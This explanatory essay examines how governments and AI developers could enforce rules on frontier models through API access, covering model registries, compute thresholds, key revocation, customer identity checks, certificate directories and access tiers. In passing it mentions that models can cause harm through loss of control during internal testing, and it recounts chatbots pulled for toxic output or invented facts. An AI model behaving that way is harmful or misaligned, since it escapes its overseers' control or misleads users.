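# Enforcing rules on frontier AI through API access: registries, key revocation and delisting

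## Why API access can be used to enforce rules

An application programming interface (API) lets one company's software send requests to a program running on another company's computers. Most of the strongest AI models reach their users this way. The company that trained the model, called the developer, keeps it on its own servers or a cloud partner's. Customers send text and get text back, but never hold a copy of the model. Because every request goes to a machine that the developer or its partner runs, those companies can block one customer, or all of them, within hours.

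Governments could require a model, its developer or its customers to appear in an official registry before anyone sells or buys API access. They could also require companies to cut off anyone who breaks the rules. The proposals mostly concern frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability available at the time, because these are the most likely to help someone build a biological weapon or automate a serious cyberattack.

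Enforcement through API access can overlap with state enforcement, which includes the fines, injunctions, inspections, market bans and prosecutions that public authorities impose through law. The two overlap when a state orders a company to cut off access. In June 2026, for example, a US government order took two models of the developer Anthropic offline. In such cases, the state gives the order and the company carries it out through its control over access.

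### One request, there and back

A small firm might sell a mathematics helper for schools without having trained a model itself. Such a firm is a deployer, a business that builds a product on a model it reaches through an API. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) sketches a similar app built on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. When a pupil types a question, the app inserts it into a template of sample questions and answers, including one that declines to answer a question about a US presidential election. This example is meant to lead the model to decline other off-topic questions. The firm can also close the pupil's account, which stops requests before they leave the app.

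If it passes, the firm's server attaches an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer account making the request. The key identifies the firm, not the pupil. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) point out in *Deployment Corrections* that second-order users like the pupil are harder to identify, and that reaching them might take data-sharing and know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which verify who a customer is, and often who owns it, before service begins.

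The request may then go through an intermediary, such as a cloud platform, marketplace, reseller or app store. Amazon and Google sell other developers' models through their clouds and apply their own conditions. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the controls that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon had documented as of May 2026. Google's cloud requires customers to give explicit consent before they can use certain advanced Anthropic models. It also scans images that customers send to Anthropic models with its own classifier for suspected child abuse imagery, separately from Anthropic's filtering. Two companies can therefore refuse the same request for different reasons.

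A firm that buys directly from the developer sends its requests to the developer's API instead. The API checks that the key is active and that the account is within its limits. Ansari found a limit of 50 requests a minute on Anthropic's lowest tier and 4,000 on its fourth. Filters may block the question or the answer. If neither is blocked, the pupil receives the answer, and the developer keeps a record of which account sent the request and how much text went each way.

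An access point is any place where a company accepts or refuses requests. A refusal at one access point does not block access through the others, so a firm that loses its key with the developer may still hold an account with a cloud platform that sells the same model. Anyone designing a sanction has to decide which access points it covers and notify all the companies that operate them.

### Why the host keeps control

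Shevlane distinguishes between using a model and having its weights, the file of numbers that a computer runs. Anyone who has the weights can copy them, but an API lets customers use the model without receiving them. He called this arrangement structured access. The developer can monitor how customers use the model, cut off those who break its terms, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. Customers without a copy of the weights can't retrain the model to remove its safeguards, unless the developer offers retraining as a service.

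Unlike recalling a physical product, withdrawing a hosted model doesn't require the developer to track down copies it has already shipped. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of AI models before sale, describes the recall of Elixir Sulfanilamide, a poisonous medicine that an American company shipped in 633 crates in 1937 without testing it for toxicity. The Food and Drug Administration sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to retrieve it, but more than 100 people had died by the time they recovered the remaining 234 gallons.

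Developers of open-weight models, who publish the weights for anyone to download, are in a weaker position than the drug company was, because anyone with a copy can make more. Restricting who first receives the weights gives limited protection. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, as Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues recount in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). O'Brien and colleagues say that the restrictions they propose are largely unenforceable for open models.

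Developers can keep some control over software that runs on the user's own machine. Shevlane lists encrypted weights that work only with a secret key, licence codes that expire, and techniques that make a model perform badly if someone alters it. He thought these methods would be hard to make work, since a determined user controls the hardware and the developer can't see what happens on it. That judgement still looks right for enforcement, which by definition targets people who would rather not comply.

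Hosting a model gives its developer full control only while no one else has the weights. Someone who steals a copy can run the model without an API key. If a cloud partner holds its own copy, the developer needs that partner's cooperation to withdraw the model completely, so O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to take particular care over partners with access to weights.

### From structured access to licences and customer checks

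Before 2022, the debate about dangerous AI research was largely about which models, code and results a laboratory should publish. OpenAI, for example, at first released only the smaller versions of GPT-2, on the theory that weaker models would write less convincing fake news. Shevlane thought this control was very imprecise because the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless uses.

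OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights and approved users one by one. It sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, such as pulling keywords from a passage, those it banned, such as spam, and those it judged case by case, such as writing social media posts. Shevlane took this as an early example of a general method, and he addressed the objection that the method gives a lot of power to companies with a commercial interest in selling access. He answered that publishing the weights lets each user do as they like but gives nobody a say over what other users do. For people to share that say, he argued, some wider body has to govern access. He compared this to the law on under-age drinking, where the state sets the rule and the shopkeeper refuses the sale. This is a good answer, but it depends on a government or some other outside body setting the rules, and until one does, the power stays with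 the developer.

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, described three ways governments could get AI developers to comply with rules: voluntary standards, a supervisory authority that punishes breaches after the fact, and licensing. A company must obtain a licence before starting an activity, and the authority can later withdraw it, whereas registration only records the activity. They suggested requiring a licence to deploy frontier models widely, and possibly to develop them too, because someone can steal a model before its release and companies already use models internally. They also warned that licensing the systems of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and that regulation can entrench the firms that are already ahead.

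Later proposals differ in how much permission they would require. *Certified Safe* proposes that a regulator authorise each large training run and then each deployment, much as the US certifies aircraft types. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) would not require a licence. Instead, developers would file information about a model before deploying it, and businesses that use frontier models would have to verify that the models are registered. The second duty gives the register some force, because an unregistered model would lose its law-abiding customers even if its developer ignored the regulator.

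The idea of checking customers came from banking, by way of computer hardware. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) started from a gap in US export controls that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips through the cloud even when they couldn't buy them. They proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of customers who use very large amounts of computing power, keep records, report those matching a high-risk profile and deny service to entities of concern. Their case for working through the cloud closely resembles Shevlane's case for the API, since a provider can shut off rented computing at any stage but nobody can recall a chip after export.

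Egan and Heim were writing about companies that train models, which differ considerably from companies that only use them. A customer training a model is typically a large, identifiable business running a long job. Ansari observes that customers of a model's API send huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by other programs. A provider can feasibly check the account holder, but knowing who or what is behind each request is much harder.

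Much of the technology needed to enforce rules through API access already exists. Ansari rated fifteen of twenty monitoring, verification and enforcement mechanisms as having a technical basis in production at a major provider, including account identification, per-customer access control and rate limits. Companies built these features for billing, security and enforcing their own terms of service. The ratings measure whether a mechanism is available, not how strong it is. Ansari notes, for instance, that the account identification now in use falls short of full regulatory know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The ratings are also mostly one person's judgement (a second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five).

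### The enforcement loop

To turn such features into enforcement, somebody has to connect them in a sequence of six steps: a condition of access, registration, monitoring, a decision, a sanction and an appeal. A starting point is O'Brien and colleagues' four stages of preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery, which they adapted from how security teams handle computer intrusions. Their scheme is for a company dealing with an incident. Enforcing a rule against someone else also requires a rule set beforehand and a way to contest the result.

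Suppose the mathematics firm's API key leaks and a stranger uses it to request malicious code. The condition of access is the terms the firm accepted when it signed up, which forbid such use. Registration connects the key to a named company with an address. Monitoring detects the requests through filters that flag their content or a sudden jump in volume. Developers' own safety policies already include these early steps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one policy that lists secure API keys, KYC screening for users with high output needs, and caps on requests, but gives that policy a score of zero for proof that its containment measures would be sufficient.

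The developer then has to decide how to respond, choosing between speed and care. O'Brien and colleagues would automate some restrictions, where harm could spread fast, and leave others to people, where the case needs deliberation. Both false alarms and missed cases are likely. In this example, an automatic block would stop the right traffic but penalize the wrong party.

The sanction doesn't have to cut off all access. O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of restriction: blocking particular users, limiting how often they can call the model, removing features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. Ansari found that Anthropic's published policy escalates from throttling an account to suspending it to terminating it. An innocent firm would want a quick appeal, because an app that loses its model may immediately have nothing to sell. The appeal's findings should also inform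 the first step, perhaps by adding a condition that deployers store their keys more safely.

### Who loses access, and who decides

The loop can end in a sanction against a customer, a model or a developer, and the consequences differ enormously.

The usual sanction against a customer is key revocation, which means cancelling the customer's credentials so that the API rejects further requests. It's the narrowest of these measures, but if the customer is a deployer, everyone who uses its app also loses service.

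The sanction against a model is withdrawal, or delisting, which means removing it from a registry, marketplace or store so that others stop offering or using it. Companies and apps can also be delisted. Developers have withdrawn hosted models before. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta took down Galactica after three days because it invented facts. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been up long enough for other businesses to depend on it. Withdrawing a model used in thousands of products could break those products and, in some industries, cause deaths. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to arrange fallback systems in advance.

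A sanction against a developer applies to everything it sells. Anderljung and colleagues note that a licence can cover either an activity, such as deploying one model, or the whole company, and that financial regulators routinely have the power to revoke a bank's permission to operate. They would deny market access only in particularly egregious cases, such as when a company repeatedly released models useful to cybercriminals and ignored explicit instructions to stop.

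Different parties can also decide when to cut off access. Developers already do so every day under their own terms of service. They have the best view of the traffic and can act fastest, but they lose revenue with each customer they drop, and a company that pulls a risky model may lose users to a competitor that keeps its own available. An industry body could ease that problem by applying one standard to all its members. Shevlane imagined a shared hub that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who gets access to what. Such a body would still depend on developers choosing to join.

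A state can order a developer to drop a customer or withdraw a model, and can back the order with penalties, but it still depends heavily on the company to carry the order out. Ansari tested his twenty mechanisms against a hostile operator with a state's resources, who runs the model rather than just using it, and found none adequate and seventeen inadequate. Against an ordinary user with few resources, he rated thirteen adequate. API control works on people outside the server, but a government has to rely on its legal powers to make the company that runs the server comply.

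## Deciding what must be registered and building the registry

Before a government can order a cut-off, it needs to know which models exist, who runs them and whom to contact in an emergency. A registry can hold this information, but its designers have to decide whether to list models, developers, deployers or access points. Their choice affects which sanctions an authority can use later.

### What the registry lists

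If a registry lists individual models, an authority can remove one that gives useful help with biological weapons and leave the developer's other models on sale. McKernon and colleagues propose such a list and discuss what should count as one model. OpenAI's original GPT-3 was a family of eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable values that training sets), and by 2024 at least fifty models fitted under the same heading. If an authority issued an order against "GPT-3", people would dispute which models it covered. McKernon and colleagues therefore want each version to have its own name within a named family, and a status showing whether it's on the market or recalled.

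New York has chosen to list developers. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Under the statute's text in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its owners and three contacts. The state will publish the names of the developers that have filed.

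Developers don't have to name any models in their filings, although the office that runs the registry can ask for more information. A school checking its mathematics helper could find out whether the developer had filed, but not whether the model behind it was in good standing. Identifying the developer is enough for a fine or a lawsuit, where the authority mainly needs to know whom to serve. To withdraw one model, the authority also needs the registry to identify individual models.

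China also lists deployers. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. A company whose app calls a model that someone else has already filed can instead complete a simpler registration with the regulator's local office. The regulator counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024, and 105 apps or features registered through the simpler procedure during that year. A list that links apps to models helps enforcement because an authority considering withdrawing a model can see beforehand which products would stop working.

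The EU's AI Act creates a database of high-risk systems, meaning those used in areas such as education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. McKernon and colleagues describe it as mainly a contact directory. It covers systems according to their use, so it might list only one of two products built on the same model. It will also matter little for a while because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

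None of these registries is a list of access points. McKernon and colleagues' proposal comes closest, with a field where developers would state whether a model runs on their own premises or through cloud services, and name the cloud companies. That would cover Amazon or Google but probably not a small company that resells access.

Foreign developers make this gap more serious. The AI Act applies to companies that put models on the EU market wherever they are based, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms, and New York's law also applies regardless of where a company has its headquarters. But a developer abroad may ignore the registry, and then a local cloud platform or app store could be the only company the authority can reach. A registry meant for cutting off access should probably have one entry per model, listing the developer and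 every approved seller.

### Where to draw the line

A registry needs a threshold, because registering every AI model would make the important ones hard to find among thousands of harmless entries. The threshold is usually based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. New York and California both set it at 10²⁶ operations, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers can calculate the figure from their hardware and the length of the training run, without waiting for tests. New York's count includes later fine-tuning and other modifications by the developer, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages.

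Compute thresholds can become outdated because developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less compute. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given standard halves every eight or nine months. If that held for two years, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model with between a sixth and an eighth of the compute, or very roughly 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the largest Chinese models released by October 2026 had used about 2 × 10²⁵. A threshold set in 2024 may therefore now miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, its term for the risk of large-scale harm.

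Developers can also stay below a training-compute threshold through distillation, which uses the output of a large model to train a smaller one. The smaller model may be nearly as capable after much less training. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the version of New York's law that the governor signed in December 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, as well as distilled models that cost more than $5 million. The final version of March 2026 adopted California's thresholds and has no separate test for distilled models. Companies now have one definition to follow in both states, but the law leaves out some of the capable models most likely to fall below the compute threshold.

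McKernon and colleagues would use several thresholds at once, and a developer would have to register any model that crossed one of them:

- 10²⁶ operations during training;
- 10¹⁴ tokens of training data, a token being a short piece of text or other data;
- 10¹² active parameters, meaning those that the model uses on average for each token;
- 10²³ operations, if the developer trained the model mainly on data from a high-risk field such as biology, chemical weapons, nuclear technology or cyberattacks, or if the model demonstrably makes dangerous work in one of these fields easier.

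They chose the figures to exclude everything released before January 2024 but cover the next generation, and they expected governments to keep revising the figures.

The difference between total and active parameters matters because many large models use only a small part of the network for any given input. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on models with at least two trillion total parameters. Only four Chinese models since mid-2024 exceed that figure, according to ChinaTalk. One is Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which, judging by its name, has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. It would cross the Chinese threshold, yet it has less than a tenth of the active parameters that McKernon and colleagues had in mind. ChinaTalk considers total parameters a much better guide to the leading Chinese models than compute. But the number is a design choice, as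 ChinaTalk points out, so a laboratory could build its next model with just under two trillion.

Tested capability comes closer to what regulators worry about. McKernon and colleagues would like to use it eventually, though in 2024 they judged the available tests inadequate. The Chinese proposal includes a version of it, which shows how hard such a rule is to draft. It covers any model in the global top ten for overall performance, specialised abilities, how often customers call it, safety, training efficiency or other measures. The draft doesn't say whose rankings count, and ranking bodies often disagree. Counting customer calls could also bring in a weak model that is cheap and popular. And if a registry relied on developers' own tests, a developer could stay off it by not running them.

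New York adds a revenue test. A frontier developer counts as large, and has to register, only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. This spares start-ups and universities, and counting affiliates stops a company from avoiding registration by placing a model in a subsidiary with little revenue. But revenue is a bad measure of danger. A laboratory funded by investors could train one of the strongest models in the world and not have to register, and a company whose sales rose sharply in February wouldn't count as large until the following January. The state would still have some information about smaller frontier developers, because they have to publish basic reports on their models and report serious incidents.

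The EU's approach seems the most sensible of these because developers can calculate a model's compute in advance and officials don't have to rely on that number alone. Compute above a threshold creates a presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider, including parameters, test results and the number of users, and treats 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a sign of high impact. A provider that disagrees can ask the Commission to reassess the designation after six months at the earliest, according to the text of Article 52 published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The arrangement gives officials considerable discretion, though, and they are still working out how to use it. The European Commission (2025) says its Joint Research Centre brought together outside experts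 from September 2024 to June 2025 to develop methods for deciding when a model might pose systemic risks.

### What an entry contains and when to file it

McKernon and colleagues considered earlier dates but chose registration before release, which gives the regulator accurate information with less paperwork. AI developers train many models that they never release, and early on they can't yet report what a model can do. The US requires earlier registration in some other industries. Drug companies must register new drugs before clinical trials begin, and pesticide makers must register before they start manufacturing.

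If developers register a model only when they deploy it, the regulator learns nothing about the model while they are using it internally. McKernon and colleagues accept that models could cause harm at this stage, through theft or a loss of control during testing, and suggest that governments extend registration to it in the long run. New York already does this in part. Its duty to file applies to developing a frontier model as well as deploying it, and large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Under current guidance, these summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter.

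McKernon and colleagues want the registry to collect only what the government needs, and mostly information that developers already have. Their fields, somewhat condensed, are these:

| Subject | What the developer reports | What stays out or is optional |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Legal name, registration or tax number, legal structure, address, emergency contact | Ownership, revenue and major clients are optional |
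| Version | Unique name, family name, release date, whether it is on the market or recalled | |
| Openness | Terms of use; whether users can get the weights, training data or source code | |
| Size and training | Total parameters and training compute, each within 10%; active parameters; amount of data, within 5%; types of data | Source and copyright status of the data |
| Architecture | General type, number and kinds of layers, types of input and output | Details that would let a rival copy the model |
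| Hardware | Total computing capacity; own premises or named cloud companies | Location of data centres |
| Security | Measures protecting the weights, training data and source code | |
| Tests | Methods and results of any evaluations the developer ran | No particular test is compulsory |
| Purpose | A few plain sentences on what the model does, and major alternative uses | A complete list of possible uses |
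| Monitoring | Safety indicators that the developer watches, levels that trigger a response, and planned responses | Direct government monitoring of the model in use |

The gaps in the right-hand column are mostly deliberate. A list of data-centre locations would help a saboteur, and governments don't always keep such information safe. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which China-based hackers obtained 22.1 million records. They leave out the source of training data because laboratories would fight the requirement hard enough to delay the whole registry.

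Most of these fields would help officials understand AI and write better rules, which is what McKernon and colleagues mainly want from a registry. Someone enforcing a cut-off would urgently need only a few of them: the exact version, its status, the emergency contact and the cloud companies that serve it. They would also want to know who owns the company, because a business that loses its access may come back under a new name. New York's statute is better on this point because it requires a privately held developer to list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or who held such a stake in it or its predecessor during the past five years. For publicly traded companies the threshold is 50%. McKernon and colleagues make ownership optional, but a registry meant for enforcement should require it.

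Keeping entries up to date is difficult because developers change their models often. McKernon and colleagues borrow a solution from the Food and Drug Administration, which lets a company register different strengths of the same medicine together. A developer would file full details for the most capable version in a family and could add lesser versions by reporting their names. It would have to file full details again when a version exceeded the previous best by some margin, such as 20% in size, compute or training data. Models released more than two years after the family's first registration (elsewhere the proposal gives three years as an example) would need a new family, since better methods could make them far more capable at the same size.

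To discourage developers from putting all their models into one family, every version would have to meet the requirements that apply to the family's most capable member. The 20% rule has a gap that McKernon and colleagues don't discuss. If each model is compared only with the latest version, a developer could release three models, each 19% larger than the last, and end up with one nearly 70% larger than the original without filing full details for any of them. Measuring from the last full submission would close this gap.

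Developers would have to confirm or correct their entries twice a year. McKernon and colleagues rejected the quarterly reports that the US Commerce Department had proposed in September 2024 because they would put constant pressure on laboratories for little extra information. They thought a year between updates was too long given the pace of the field. New York's disclosure statements last two years, but developers must renew them sooner if the model changes hands or the reported facts change materially.

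Any of these timetables works for a model's description, but all would be too slow for the status field if companies relied on it to decide whether to serve a request, since a withdrawal should appear as soon as it takes effect. It makes sense to keep descriptions and status separate, with a detailed file that developers review every few months and a short status record that the authority can change at once.

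The status record also has to be public, or at least visible to every company that sells or uses the model. McKernon and colleagues would restrict access to the registry to approved officials, except for a search page where anyone can look up whether a developer has registered a particular model. They would also give each model a unique identifier and issue digital certificates to registered developers, similar to those that let a web browser confirm it has reached the right website. These features would help businesses meet the duty they propose to use only registered models.

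### Whether entry is a record or a permission

McKernon and colleagues explicitly reject a licence because they think licensing suits mature fields such as medicine, where regulators know which safeguards reduce the risks and can check that they are in place. They argue that safety tests and security standards in AI are too immature for that, so a licence would slow releases and impose requirements whose effects nobody understands well. They accept that a government might later build a licensing scheme on top of the registry, but deny that the registry is a covert way to introduce one.

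In practice, registration can resemble licensing. If a developer has to register before release, and businesses may not use unregistered models, then registration is a condition of selling. It differs from a licence in the reasons an official can give for refusing. Under McKernon and colleagues' scheme, an official could object that an entry is missing or false, but couldn't refuse a complete and honest entry on the grounds that the model looks dangerous.

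A developer that truthfully reported that its model had failed a safety test for help with biological weapons would have met all the registry's requirements. A government would need some other legal power to take the model off the market.

New York's registry works in a similar way. A large developer can't lawfully operate unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs, but the statute doesn't require officials to approve the model. It is unclear how strictly the state will enforce these rules. The Paypers (2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that don't register.

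The EU's list of models with systemic risk differs from both. The Act requires the Commission to publish the list and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Being on the list brings extra duties, such as assessing and reducing the risk of large-scale harm. Providers would generally prefer to be off it, so removing a model would not work as a sanction. Enforcement comes from the Commission's AI Office, which since 2 August 2026 has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and require corrections.

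China uses registration both to record AI services and to permit them. Its algorithm registry, announced in 2021, is a record of services that are already running. According to McKernon and colleagues, providers report their name, field of application and a self-assessment within ten days of launch. The later procedure for generative AI is closer to a permission, because officials examine a service before it gets a filing number and opens to the public. Apps that merely call a model go through a lighter registration, because the regulator has already examined the model.

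China's Announcement 48 shows how registration can prepare the way for licensing. In the announcement, issued on 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, prohibiting exports of 14 and requiring licences for the other 26. The new entries for large models cover their weights, source code, architecture and training methods. The ministry allowed a month for comments but required companies to start registering exports of all 40 technologies immediately, including exports already under way. According to ChinaTalk, no earlier revision of the list had come with interim registration. The newsletter interprets the requirement as a way to collect data before deciding what to license.

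A company has to register if it sells or licenses the technology abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add further triggers. The form covers the recipient, the user and the intended use, as well as exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suspects may refer to publishing weights. None of the named triggers mentions answering a foreign customer's requests through an API, where the weights stay in China. The controls also don't apply to technology that is already public, which gives laboratories a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

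### Open banking as a model for an AI directory

A list is much more powerful when computers check it automatically, as they already do in open banking. Open banking lets customers share their bank account data with another company, such as a budgeting app, or have that company start a payment. The company connects through the bank's API, and the bank has to be sure that the company is allowed to do this.

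Suppose a British start-up has written a budgeting app. It first applies to the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, for permission to read account information. Once approved, it enrols in a directory run by the body that oversees open banking in the UK, and obtains a digital certificate. The certificate works only with a secret key that the start-up keeps on its own servers, so someone who copied the certificate couldn't use it.

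Each time the app connects to a bank, its server presents the certificate and proves that it holds the matching key. The bank's server checks that the certificate is genuine and current. It can also check what the company is allowed to do. EU technical standards, for instance, require certificates to carry the company's authorisation number, its regulator's name and its role, so that a bank can refuse a payment request from a company authorised only to read accounts. The bank also asks its customer to approve the connection.

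If the regulator withdraws the start-up's permission, it updates its public register, and the directory or certificate issuer cancels the credentials. The start-up's next attempt to connect to any bank then fails. The regulator doesn't have to write to each bank or wait for its legal review.

This depends on the certificates matching the register, but a certificate can be out of date. In the EU, private companies issue the certificates, while public authorities keep the register of who has permission. An issuer might not learn immediately that a company has lost its authorisation. A bank that checked only the certificate would then keep letting the company in, so careful banks check the register too.

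Brexit showed that authorities could cut off a whole group of companies this way. In July 2020 the European Banking Authority announced that UK companies' certificates under the EU rules would be revoked when the transition period ended that December. The UK regulator had to change its rules so that British apps could use a different kind of certificate to keep connecting to British banks.

An AI version could copy most of this system. The mathematics firm would register as a deployer and receive a certificate, which its server would present along with its API key. The developer's API and every cloud platform selling the model would check the certificate. If an authority removed the firm from the directory, the firm could no longer get around the sanction by switching sellers. Models could also have certificates, which cloud platforms would check before serving them, so withdrawing a model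 would take a single change to the directory. To reduce the risk of out-of-date certificates, the directory could issue certificates that last only a day and refuse to renew them once a company or model lost its status.

Other parts of open banking would be much harder to copy. Reading a balance and moving money are separate operations, so a bank can tell from a request which one an app wants to do. A request to a language model is ordinary text, so even if a certificate stated that a firm's role was teaching mathematics, a server couldn't reliably tell from each request whether the firm was keeping to it. Open banking also involves the bank's customer, who approves the connection and may notice if something goes wrong. There is no equivalent for language models, since the likely victims of a cyberattack have no part in the request that helps someone prepare it.

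Banks also have to accept authorised companies, whereas AI developers can generally choose their customers. An AI certificate would therefore permit a firm to buy access but not guarantee that any developer would sell it. If governments wanted the directory to limit developers' power over their customers as well as enforce rules, they would need to require developers to serve certified firms, with exceptions for safety. The directory also could not control who uses copies of open-weight models.

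Another obstacle is the number of companies. Regulators can examine each business that wants to read bank accounts, but far more businesses call AI models, many of them tiny, and examining them all would take an enormous staff. A workable directory might cover only the most capable models, or only customers above a certain volume, with a light registration like China's for everyone else. It would also need a quick way to restore entries, because removing a firm by mistake would disconnect it from every seller at once.

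## Issuing and revoking API keys

Removing a firm from a directory has no effect until servers refuse its requests. Every access point therefore needs a way to tell which customer is calling and whether that customer is still in good standing. Commercial services today usually do this by checking an API key.

### Keys, tokens and certificates

The mathematics firm from the earlier example would start by opening an account with the developer. It would give an email address and a payment card, accept the terms of service and create a key on the account's settings page.

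An API key is normally static, meaning it keeps working until someone cancels it. Static keys are easy to set up, but anyone who copies one can use it from any computer. Programmers often leak keys by publishing code that contains them. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, scans public code for keys and alerts the companies that issued them. Anthropic deactivates any of its keys that GitHub reports.

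Customers can usually hold several keys, perhaps one for each product, so that they can replace a leaked one without interrupting the others. If a regulator ordered a developer to cancel only one key, the customer could log in and create another a minute later. The sanction therefore has to cover the account, all its keys and any new account the same customer tries to open.

Cloud platforms often use short-lived tokens instead. The customer's server proves its identity to a sign-in service, which issues a signed token that expires after a set time (by default an hour on Google's cloud). The server running the model checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the sign-in service for each request. The expiry time also limits how long a thief can use a copied token. To ban a customer, the platform stops issuing it new tokens, but a token issued just before the ban keeps working until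 it expires, unless the servers also check a list of cancelled tokens.

An ordinary API key or token works for whoever holds it. The client certificates used in open banking are harder to steal, because a thief would generally have to break into the customer's server to get the matching secret key. But certificates take more effort to install and renew, and a two-person company might struggle with them. It would make sense to keep static keys for ordinary models and require certificates, or at least short-lived tokens, for models with dangerous capabilities.

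### What a check on the customer can establish

A developer knows very little about a customer who opens an account with an email address and a payment card. If the developer closes the account, the same person can come back with a new email address and card. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are meant to make the ban apply to a person or company.

OpenAI introduced a check of this kind in 2025. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* that organisations would need to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document before using certain future models. Applicants submit the document and a selfie, which must match. According to OpenAI's help page, checks commonly fail because the document has expired, the photograph is blurry or cropped, or the details don't match the account. One applicant who sent a screen capture instead of a photograph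 of the physical document found no option on the settings page to try again.

Each identity document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to a user in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. This stops one person from quickly verifying many accounts. It also inconveniences consultants who run accounts for several clients, which was the user's complaint.

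A matching passport and selfie show that a real person with a genuine document took part in the application, but not that the person works for the company or what either intends to do. To check the company, a developer can look up its name, number, address and directors in an official company register, and ask for proof that the applicant may act for it. This establishes that the company legally exists, but a shell company with no real business can have valid papers.

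Ownership is even harder to check. Anthropic already refused to sell in China, but Chinese companies could buy access through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to organisations controlled from places where it doesn't sell, wherever they operate. The ban includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places.

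Indirect ownership can be ambiguous. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Germany. Multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese company 36% of the German firm, which is below the limit. But the Chinese company controls the holding company, which controls the German firm, so following control down the chain puts the firm over the limit. The US Treasury follows the chain when it applies financial sanctions to companies owned by sanctioned people. Any developer or regulator with an ownership rule has to choose a method and tell customers which one it uses.

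A fixed percentage also misses other kinds of control, such as a right to appoint most of the directors or a large loan that the lender can call in. Anthropic's rule covers control as well as the 50% figure, so the company can refuse such customers, but it then has to make a judgement that a customer could reasonably dispute.

Whatever the rule, developers have to repeat the check whenever a company changes owners. They also can't infer the nationality of a firm's employees from its ownership, which became important in June 2026. Even a careful check does little to stop someone who uses a stolen key or another person's identity documents.

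KYC mostly makes punishment last longer and helps investigators find people after misuse. It is a weak predictor of who will misuse a model. To predict misuse, the developer has to monitor what customers do. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs does, while the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology.

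### Access tiers for riskier capabilities

Checking every customer thoroughly would be slow and expensive, so developers ask for more proof as the capabilities become riskier. For example, anyone with a payment card might get access to the ordinary models, verified organisations to the most advanced ones, and a small group of approved specialists to a version with fewer safeguards.

Cybersecurity is the clearest case for tiered access because defenders and attackers make the same requests. A bank's security team and a criminal might use identical words to ask a model to find an exploitable flaw in some code. The developer can't tell them apart from the text, so it has to rely on what it knows about the customer. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, lets individuals verify their identity and companies apply on behalf of their security teams. Through Project Glasswing,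 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model for defensive work.

The developer records a permission on the customer's account. When a request arrives, the server checks the permission to determine which filters to apply. It might allow the bank's request for a working exploit but block the same request from the mathematics firm. The developer can also remove the permission without changing the rest of the account, which is a much milder sanction than a ban.

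*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for access tiers, which let developers vet experts, control the environment in which those experts work and limit their own liability. But each laboratory sets its tiers ad hoc, and RUSI asks who decides on them, by what published criteria, and what people can do if they don't qualify. It also reports that some security researchers don't understand what kind of access they have received.

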